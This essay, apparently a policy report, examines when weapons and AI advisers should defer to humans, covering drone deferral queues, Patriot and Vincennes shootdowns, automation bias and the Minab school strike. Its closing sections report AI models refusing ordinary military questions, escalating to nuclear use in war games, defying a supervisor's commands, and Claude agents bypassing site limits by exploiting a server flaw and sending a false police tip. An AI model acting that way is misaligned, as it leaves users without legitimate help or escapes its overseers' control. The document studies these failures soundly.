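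In Ukraine, drones often can't refer a decision to their pilots because Russian jamming cuts the link in the last part of the flight, when the camera's view of the target is best. Horowitz told Schneider that Ukrainian pilots have tried several remedies. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which can stretch for kilometres and is immune to radio jamming but can be cut. Others finish the attack on their own after losing contact, and these may carry a stored library of the kinds of target they are allowed to hit. Such a drone is completing a human decision if it hits the vehicle a pilot chose before the link failed, but it is making a new decision if it uses the library to pick a different one. Semafor reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to pick a different target when jammed.

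In the same war, some systems save time while still leaving the decision to people. Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets drones fly themselves to an area and circle there until an operator tells them which targets to strike. A National Guard operator told The Straits Times that it had been highly effective against massed assaults that might have been too fast for individually flown drones. The operator's decision adds little delay because the drones are already close to the target, but waiting there leaves the drones more exposed.

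**Planned strikes on fixed targets** are at the other extreme. If planners have two days to prepare an attack on a fuel depot, a ten-minute question to headquarters has almost no effect on the mission, because the depot will still be there. Such a mission could have a deferral rate close to 100% without losing a target. Delay matters more once the weapon is in flight, because a question about workers who have just arrived at the depot is useful only if the answer comes while the weapon can still turn away.

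### How an enemy could exploit predictable deferral

An enemy who knows what triggers a drone's requests to its operator can try to trigger more of them. In the queue example, fewer than one convincing decoy a minute would raise the requests from 1.0 to 1.8 a minute and the average wait from one minute to five. Even decoys that don't fool the operator take up the operator's time, and the real targets can move while the queue is long.

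An enemy can also exploit the delay. If drones usually wait two minutes for permission, units that expose themselves for one minute are fairly safe. Frequent deferral also makes jamming more valuable, because an enemy who blocks the reply can trigger whatever the drone does without one. Jamming protects the enemy if the drone holds fire by default. If the drone attacks by default, jamming removes the last human check, which an enemy who cared little for civilians could use to their advantage.

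Commanders can limit the damage by merging repeated questions about similar objects, keeping a reserve operator for surges and moving urgent requests to the front of the queue. Testers can flood the system with ambiguous objects and measure how long real requests then wait. Removing the human would remove these weaknesses, but a machine that never defers is also predictable. The decoy that wastes 30 seconds of an operator's time would instead draw a missile, or lead the machine to attack something the enemy wanted it to hit.

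### Will adversaries wait for a human?

The British official's argument that adversaries won't care about keeping a human in the loop is also common in Ukraine. blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026) reports that one expert compared swarms to the Manhattan Project and asked listeners to imagine the Nazis or the Russians getting the atomic bomb first. Semafor reports that other NATO countries are debating whether to relax their constraints.

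The argument combines two claims, and the evidence for each is mixed. One is that adversaries will remove humans from attack decisions. Russia's V2U, which can attack without an operator, supports this claim. But the Russian state arms group Rostec has also tested a system in which one operator controls ten attack drones, which strike only after the operator confirms the target, according to Soha's *Rostec thử nghiệm công nghệ cho phép 10 drone tấn công*, a Vietnamese report. Armed forces that worry about wasting munitions or hitting their own troops have reasons other than ethics to keep a person involved.

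The other claim is that the side without humans in the decision wins because it is faster. That depends on how much of the total time the human takes. If finding a target, sending a drone and attacking takes 20 minutes, removing a one-minute wait for human approval saves 5%. If an encounter between two opposing drones lasts 90 seconds, the same wait probably decides the outcome. The argument is strong for defence against missiles and other drones, and weak for most attacks on buildings or parked vehicles.

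Some of the gains from autonomy come from automating the journey. A Ukrainian battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of adopting group control, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). The operator marks an area on a map, the drones fly there without satellite navigation, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. Deliveries rose even though a person still handled the hardest part of each flight, but the ministry doesn't say what else changed that month, and cargo drones don't choose whom to attack.

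People who build these systems are also less eager to remove the human than the race argument implies. Alex Fink, chief executive of Swarmer, whose software Ukrainian forces have used in combat since April 2024, told AFP that nobody can yet trust the technology with even tactical decisions about which targets matter, and that people should remain in control. Swarmer's drones either hand over to human pilots for the attack or strike targets that operators have selected. Swarmer has commercial reasons to sound responsible, but it would also profit from selling more autonomy. A senior US special operations officer said troops must be "careful" that AI delivers violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to Semafor.

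Supporters of more autonomy can fairly answer that the successful examples involve only a few drones per operator, and that one person can't approve separate targets for hundreds of them, as the queue example shows. Nobody would be satisfied with a human who approves targets in form only because there are too many requests to review. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September. But the machine doesn't have to decide everything, because an armed force can also send its operators fewer, better-chosen questions or train more operators. It is also still bound by the law of war when its adversary ignores that law.

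### Asking fewer and better questions

Granting **authority in advance** removes the need for some requests. A commander might let drones attack artillery within a two-kilometre square for 30 minutes. If this halved the requests in the queue example at a deferral rate of 45%, the average wait would drop from five minutes to about 55 seconds. But the commander decides earlier, knowing less about who will be in the square. Authority in advance is therefore better suited to open sea, or to a strip of front line that civilians have left, than to a town. A short time limit reduces the risk that civilians will be in the square, as long as jamming doesn't block the renewal.

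With a **grouped request**, one answer covers several machines. In the Rostec test, one drone found the target and sent its coordinates to the others, and a single confirmation released the whole group. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that a Ukrainian unit assigned a five-bomber raid to one operator to save manpower. When ten drones need confirmation for the same tank, one answer is enough, so grouping their requests eliminates nine of them without losing anything.

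Suppose one approval covers ten different targets, each 95% likely to be valid. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are valid is only about 60%. Approving them together saves the operator time only if some targets go unchecked. Testers can distinguish this case from several drones attacking one target by counting targets per approval instead of drones per approval.

A drone can also get better at choosing which decisions to refer to a person. Kaza and colleagues ran another experiment in which software sorted 30 radar contacts and referred some to a person. One version always referred seven contacts and ignored its sensor data when choosing them. The other referred the contacts for which a human answer was expected to reduce the total loss most, allowing for the operator's workload. It referred a similar number overall, rarely more than nine in a round, and its results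 were clearly better for the 14 people whose data were included. In the team's simulations, a version that fixed the number of referrals but chose them well did almost as well as the full method, so most of the benefit came from choosing which contacts to refer. The version that always referred seven was a weak baseline, though, because few engineers would design a system that ignored its own sensor data.

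Asking early can also reduce the time lost to deferral. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several office agents that share one busy person. Each agent can look for a missing fact itself, ask the person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent with other work is often better off asking early, because it can work while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that ranks each question in isolation is always best, because answering one question delays the others. In simulations with three or four tasks, their method reduced the total cost by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules.

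A drone could use the same idea by asking about a truck that is still three minutes away. If the answer comes before the truck arrives, asking causes no delay. If a clearer picture shows that the vehicle is a tractor, the drone can withdraw the request and shorten the queue for everyone else. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and includes no enemy, but this part of the argument doesn't depend on either assumption.

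The simplest way to shorten the wait is to add another operator. At a deferral rate of 45%, a second person sharing the same queue would cut the average wait from five minutes to about 38 seconds. Armies short of people, such as Ukraine's, adopt autonomy partly to avoid needing more operators, so they should count the extra ones when they calculate how much manpower a system saves.

### When no answer comes

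Every system that defers to a human needs a default for when nobody replies. That default determines which kind of mistake a long queue or a jammed link will produce.

| Default | What silence leads to | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and keep watching | Missed engagements and more exposure | Vehicles near civilians |
| Hold fire and fly home | Missed engagements, but the drone survives | A long loss of contact |
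| Finish an attack that a person has approved | A wrongful engagement if the scene has changed | The last seconds of flight towards an identified target |
| Attack unless a person objects | Attacks that nobody has reviewed | Incoming missiles |

Attacking unless a person objects can look like close supervision even when the person rarely answers in time. Suppose the drones in the queue example attack if the operator hasn't objected within 30 seconds. At a deferral rate of 25%, about 61% of requests would still be unanswered when the time ran out. At 45%, the drones would refer nearly half of their decisions to a person and attack without a reply in about 90% of those cases. If they held fire instead, they would lose targets because of the same delays.

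A system's default must also depend on whether it is unsure or lacks permission. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) studies robots that can decide whether to join the operator's queue or carry on alone, which keeps a team from standing idle. That works for a search robot unsure which corridor to take. An armed drone might reasonably do the same when it has authority to attack and is unsure only whether a vehicle is a truck. When it lacks authority, it has to hold fire, however long the queue or valuable the target. The duty to terminate or ask in Directive 3000.09 is consistent with this.

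Testers can check a default by cutting the link at different moments in a mission, including just after a request and just before impact. Trials without communications are feasible, since *GURU* (2026) describes an earlier DARPA programme, CODE, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials with communications offline and satellite navigation unavailable. The log should record whether each attack followed a person's approval, an authority granted in advance or a timer that ran out, because the damage to the target doesn't show which it was.

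## Do the people who are asked decide better than the system?

A log entry that a person approved an attack isn't evidence that the person improved the decision. The deferral rule implies that asking a person helps only if they have something the system lacks. That could be extra information, judgment about how much risk to farm workers is justified by attacking a truck, or time, if headquarters can spend an hour on a question that a drone must settle in seconds. It could also be legitimacy, because some decisions belong to a particular officer.

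Legitimacy might be a reason to let a human operator decide even when the system is more accurate. A person can refuse an unlawful order, explain a choice to the families of the dead and stand trial for it. If a drone makes the wrong decision 2% of the time and its operator 4%, leaving 1,000 decisions to the operator produces 20 more mistakes, some of them fatal. Anyone who wants the operator to decide would have to argue that these benefits are worth the extra mistakes. The argument also requires that the operator had a real chance to decide differently. Otherwise the army would be punishing someone for a decision they didn't really make.

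### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 22 March, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot's crew thought the missile was coming for them and fired in self-defence on the computer's recommendation, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself to friendly forces had failed, though it had seemed to the aircraft's crew to be working (FlightGlobal 2004).

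The Patriot crew could have prevented the shootdown by waiting. They had about a minute to decide. According to a UK Ministry of Defence summary, the British board of inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board also criticised the rules of engagement and said the computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were generic when they should have been based on the known Iraqi threat.

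Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that a person would take a second look before anything fired. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this safeguard failed. In April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer didn't know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F-18 instead.

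The safeguard had nominally added human control, since a log would show that an officer released the launchers, but the officer had not meant to approve an attack. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

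The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably stopped every one. But Patriot also mistakenly engaged two allied aircraft. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles, so the error rate was about one in 20,000 flights. The two mistakes still made up 18% of the system's 11 engagements, because real targets were as rare as they were on the ammunition road.

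The board recommended more operator oversight and control. Hawley agrees that the Army trusted the system naively, but he is less confident that people can supervise it. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' ability to keep track of aircraft, which they would have needed to supervise the system.

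The Army later taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened training much and still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. He also wrote that similar mistakes recurred in tests when events did not follow the script. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

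After the F-18 incident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so it is not known how many the delay would have let through.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and controls the ship's missiles, correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but sailors reported that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The captain, Will Rogers, had the authority to hold fire. He received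 no reply to radio warnings, believed the reports and approved the launch about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the ship's recorded data. It concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led sailors to misread the information. But the design made misreading easier, because the large displays did not show altitude. An operator had to watch changing numbers on a small screen to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

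*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdown as one of four cases to support a theory that flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents. Another case is the 2017 collision of the USS John McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a computer's wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew acted against correct data. Telling operators to trust computers less might have saved the Tornado, but not the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. Both crews needed a quick way to check one specific fact, such as whether the aircraft was climbing.

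### A firefight in Afghanistan

People also make such mistakes without any automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 27-hour firefight in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst. After twenty hours, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. One Ranger was shot and wounded, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

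He concludes that people should keep making lethal decisions in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He also thinks that software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day.

Ramos's story is weak evidence that people decide better than machines, because he had experienced troops, air support and working radios and still got it wrong. It is better evidence for the argument about responsibility, because he knew what he was approving, could have refused, and answered for the result, unlike the Patriot officer who didn't realise that an order would launch a missile.

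The firefight also shows why agreement between sources can be misleading. Soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is close are more likely to see movement as hostile, so three reports may be weaker evidence than three independent ones. The same applies to an operator who sees a drone's label before looking at the picture.

### Measuring automation bias

Experiments can measure automation bias more directly than inquiries, because the experimenters know the right answers. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult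 the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

The pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make some operators more credulous. However, the participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Comparable published experiments with serving air-defence crews or drone operators are hard to find, so the size of the bias among trained people in combat is largely unknown.

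A test of operators should compare their error rates with no advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice. Suppose an operator makes the wrong decision 10% of the time alone, 3% with correct advice and 30% with wrong advice. This operator clearly has automation bias, because wrong advice triples the error rate. If the advice is wrong 5% of the time, the overall error rate is

0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 30% = 4.35%

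The biased operator still does much better with the software than without it, and slightly better than the software's own 5% error rate. But if an enemy's decoys make the advice wrong half the time, the operator's error rate rises to 16.5%, and the operator would do better without the software. The software stops helping once about 26% of its advice is wrong, which an army would not discover if it tested only with reliable advice.

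### What a high approval rate means

If operators approve 99% of a system's recommendations, the system may be excellent, or the operators may be approving them without checking. The approval rate alone doesn't show which.

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. One reviewer checks them carefully. Another rejects as many as the first, but chooses them more or less at random. The last row uses the earlier penalties of 100 for a wrongful engagement and 10 for a missed engagement.

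| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets rejected | 40 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Valid targets rejected | 19 of 950 | 56 of 950 |
| Approval rate | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Total penalty | 1,190 | 5,260 |

With no reviewer, the penalty would be 5,000, so the careless reviewer makes the results slightly worse, despite having the same approval rate as the careful one.

Evaluators can learn more from rejections when reviewers record their reasons. A reviewer who writes "Our own patrol is in that building" has used information the software lacked. "Image unclear" may only reflect the software's own low confidence, in which case a stricter confidence threshold could reject the same targets. Evaluators can also follow up rejected targets to see whether the reasons were right, though operators under pressure will soon learn to pick the first reason on a menu.

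**Time per decision** can show that a reviewer had too little time for a proper check. If opening the latest satellite image takes 20 seconds and the typical approval takes eight, reviewers are giving most approvals without opening it. A long decision proves less, because the reviewer may have been waiting for a slow computer. Comparing easy cases with difficult ones is more informative, since a reviewer who spends eight seconds on both probably isn't telling them apart.

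**Planted errors** directly measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. Testers could add known mistakes to a list of targets, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers reject. Airport security does something similar when it inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The software must automatically block any planted target that a reviewer approves. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 planted errors has a true detection rate between about 66% and 90%, provided the planted errors resemble real ones. Testers should also count how many valid targets the reviewer rejects.

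Buyers have to ask for these features early, because an interface that doesn't record what a reviewer opened, or for how long, can't supply that evidence later. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and recommends certification before the military awards a contract.

### The strike on the school in Minab

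On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The fullest account of the Pentagon's internal inquiry is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times, which relies on unnamed officials involved in the inquiry.

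They described a series of failures. The site had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

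Staff entered the site, with its old label, into Maven, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders choose and coordinate attacks. The site emerged as a recommended target for the first day, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated information, and the officials thought these staff had relied on it too much. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

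Nobody from the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and Hegseth had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one. If an independent check took half an hour per target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Ten people could do that in a little over a week, but one person would need about three months. Planners could also have checked only the targets near homes and schools.

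A UN fact-finding mission investigated separately, using satellite images, videos and interviews with 73 people. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had recklessly failed to update its data and confirm that the building was a military target, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If so, the missiles worked as designed, and an accuracy test would have counted two hits. The mission is not a court, and the US government rejected its report.

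The evidence does not establish that AI chose the school by itself, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out. The article also notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said people keep the final say over what to attack. It is also unknown how long anyone spent reviewing this target, what they looked at, or whether a civilian-harm review would have caught the mistake. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late September. CNN had reported in July that the Pentagon delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

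Human approval offered little protection if the reviewers depended on the same outdated record as the software. Someone in American intelligence had noticed the changes, but that knowledge did not reach the people making the decision. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The remedy need not be another human reviewer, because software may be more reliable than a tired analyst at comparing the date of a target's last verification with newer images.

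### Control before launch

A person who approves an attack may have little control over it, while a person who sets a weapon's limits and then loses contact with it might still have a good deal. The dispute is over what counts as "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 popularised in 2013 when it called for such control over individual attacks. Diplomats in Geneva now prefer "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but they still disagree about what counts.

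Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, thinks that some versions of the demand, by requiring live supervision, effectively ban any weapon that operates without it. Wood (2026) argues that commanders can control a weapon by setting its targets and operating limits beforehand, and by linking each deployment to a specific human decision. He compares this to setting an office thermostat, which adjusts the heating without further instructions, although the person who set it still controls the temperature and answers for the result.

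In a more elaborate version, the thermostat learns to keep its owner comfortable. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visitor with a medical condition may fall ill. Wood concludes that the owner had control and failed to use it properly, perhaps by forgetting about the visitor. He calls systems that carry out their users' decisions "will-extending" and distinguishes them from "will-offloading" ones. A drone ordered to destroy military trucks on the east bank until dawn would probably be will-extending, and one told to do whatever helps win the battle would probably be will-offloading.

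The Patriot cases partly support this argument. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the computer, so it had less control over the outcome than whoever wrote the criteria for classifying missiles. But those criteria, set in advance, were wrong. How well such limits control a weapon depends on how well the people who set them can foresee what it will meet, and an enemy will try to surprise them. A thermostat has no enemy, and its owner can usually undo a mistake. Wood also assumes that armed forces are trying to obey the law, but a treaty has to restrain some that aren't.

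Hepworth and colleagues go further and propose replacing meaningful human control, which they think implies micromanagement, with "meaningful human command". In the Australian doctrine they draw on, a commander holds responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is a narrower authority over how others carry out orders. A commander could therefore give up moment-to-moment control of a machine and remain accountable for it, as with a distant platoon. One weakness in the comparison is that a platoon leader who exceeds the commander's intent can be held to account as well as the commander. Since a machine can't be, all of the responsibility falls on people who may not have been able to predict what it would do.

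Defenders of live control reply that autonomous weapons need a person as a fail-safe, because machines make different mistakes from people. Researchers have tricked image-recognition software into labelling a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle, which almost no person would do. Even if a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, a person watching it could catch some of its mistakes. Some defenders would therefore make live control the default, with exceptions set by international agreement for particular weapons and uses, such as missile defence.

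That reply depends on the person having the time and information to notice the mistake, which the Patriot crews lacked. It is most convincing when the situation can change after launch in ways that a person would learn about but the weapon would not detect. Little is likely to change while a ship's gun fires at a missile 20 seconds away. But conditions may change while a drone patrols a river until dawn, and if a ceasefire begins at midnight, someone has to be able to contact the drone.

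## Do current AI models show restraint, and can tests before fielding establish it?

Most public evidence about restraint in today's AI concerns large language models, the AI behind chatbots. Michael Horowitz told Schneider that the Pentagon was not using these models to power autonomous weapons. The Ukrainian drones he described, which can finish an attack after being jammed, use a narrower program trained to recognise particular targets. But military headquarters are starting to use language models for advice, and a model that readily recommends force can influence a commander's decision.

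### War games with language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. On every turn, both leaders announced an intention and then chose an action without knowing the other's choice. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

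In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Eight of the available actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was returning to its starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

| Share of games in which the model reached | Tactical nuclear use or higher | A strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
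|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading because it includes all-out wars that the model didn't choose. Each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so GPT-5.2's 14% is two games. In both, GPT-5.2 chose a severe but lesser action, and the simulation changed it to all-out war. The simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. A score based on outcomes alone would rank GPT-5.2 as the least restrained of the three, although it reached tactical nuclear use least often.

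GPT-5.2's restraint also depended on whether the game had a deadline. It reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without one and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may have contributed.

In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost to both other models, and Payne calls it "pathologically passive". The game rewarded gains over the opponent and gave no credit for avoiding a nuclear war. A buyer who counts only destroyed trucks likewise gives no credit for restraint.

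A much larger study recorded far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 short scenarios and varied them to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could avoid escalation, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. The combined share for nuclear threats and nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

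Part of the difference between the two studies comes from the number of choices in each game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing on each, so a typical game contained about 31 choices. If each choice had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include nuclear use at least once. The setting probably accounts for much of the rest, because Payne's models faced an opponent who kept escalating.

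Jensen and colleagues also found that models often gave different answers to the same question. They asked each question five times with the options in a new order, and a model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear option at least once, so two officers who consulted it separately could get very different advice. A model can also be consistent without being restrained, as Gemini was the most consistent model in a crisis and chose nuclear use most often.

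This line of research dates from 2024, when Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4, in charge of invented countries. All five tended to escalate early on, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises that study and a 2025 one by Xu and colleagues, who tested 12 newer models. Some launched simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger. This disobedience is more relevant to deference than the other results, since Payne's models played heads of state and had nobody above them to obey.

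### What a simulated crisis can show about a fielded system

A war game can show that a model is capable of a behaviour and what makes that behaviour more likely. How often the behaviour occurs in the game depends on the scenarios the researchers wrote, so the game can't show how often a fielded system would behave that way. Some of Payne's prompts cast a model as the aggressor and told it that "this opportunity may not come again". Calmer prompts might have produced fewer nuclear strikes.

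The multiple-choice questions in the nuclear benchmark had no option to defer, whether by requesting more information or consulting an ally, so a model that would have deferred had to choose something else. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers to crisis questions. Across all topics, models that chose it mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

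Jensen and colleagues also did not collect answers from people to compare with the models' answers, although they cite an earlier US-China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. A fielded adviser has its own instructions, documents and software tools, any of which could change its behaviour, so they want evaluators to test each such configuration separately.

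Testers could still use the method by giving planning software the same strike request twice, once with two days to decide and once with two minutes, and changing nothing else. If the software recommends waiting only when it has two days, commanders who use it need to know that before a crisis.

### When restraint is misplaced

Models also hold back when they shouldn't. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, asked 31 public models 221 questions that US Army veterans had written as realistic requests from soldiers. Outright refusal rates ranged from 26% for DeepSeek R1 to 98% for Nova 2 Lite. Some models also gave vague answers or changed the subject, in up to 21% of cases.

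The veterans deliberately wrote questions that a model might consider unsafe, so these figures don't estimate how often models refuse ordinary military work. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and has a commercial interest in showing that public ones are unsuitable. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of questions about military rules, the highest refusal rate was only 1.7%. But the refusals tended to concern serious matters, such as when a soldier may attack or how to treat detainees. If a model refuses to tell a soldier whether the rules of engagement permit an attack, the soldier may go ahead without knowing that they forbid it.

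GPT-5.2 refused 95% of the veterans' questions, yet it escalated to tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model will be restrained in using force. The discrepancy may arise because models learn to refuse requests that sound dangerous, and a request to play a head of state in a game doesn't sound dangerous.

Whether a refusal is a mistake can also depend on who is asking. A public chatbot might sensibly refuse a question about a terrorist group's tactics, because it can't reliably tell a soldier who is studying them from someone who wants to copy them. The same refusal might be a mistake from a model on a closed military network, where users can be assumed to be authorised.

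Refusing also differs from deferring, because a refusal doesn't pass the question to anyone with authority. FitzGerald and colleagues distinguish refusals from deflections and from cases in which a model lacks the information to answer. Military testers could use the same distinctions. An officer can supply missing information, or look elsewhere after a clear refusal, but may mistake a deflection for an answer.

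### Working around limits instead of stopping

In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed cases in which its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company described most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

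In one case, Claude Mythos Preview got an error message from a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used the flaw to run commands there and finish its calculations. A weapon that bypassed its limits this way would violate the requirement in Directive 3000.09 to terminate the engagement or ask its operator before continuing.

Other cases involved different faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. It had apparently understood the limit but misjudged which step was final. In a separate run, Haiku sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Clearer instructions might have prevented the false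 tip but probably would not have protected the university's server, yet a single count of violations would combine these cases.

Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The White House nevertheless announced that AI companies must notify affected parties of such incidents. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and that others had meddled with government sites.

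Training may have encouraged some of this behaviour. Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around restrictions on their tools, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. An exercise that rewards only completed missions would teach a drone to keep going, because it gives no credit for stopping, just as the graders give no credit to an agent that declines to act.

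A list of incidents doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the times a model met a restriction and stopped. Websites are also very different from battlefields. But the models were acting through real tools, and Pochampally's test suggested that actions are better evidence about respect for limits than answers to a questionnaire.

### Reliability in the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

Reliability also came up in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contractual limits on the use of Anthropic's models. Horowitz told Schneider that Anthropic considered language models unsuited to powering autonomous weapons. He thought this was probably right, and said it was also why the Pentagon wasn't using them that way or talking about doing so. He saw no real disagreement between the two sides about what the technology could do at the time, and called the dispute "needless".

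He did object to Anthropic's phrase "fully autonomous weapons", because nobody knows what it means. That vagueness is a problem for testing as well as for contracts, since a tester can't check whether a product stays within a limit that the two parties understand differently.

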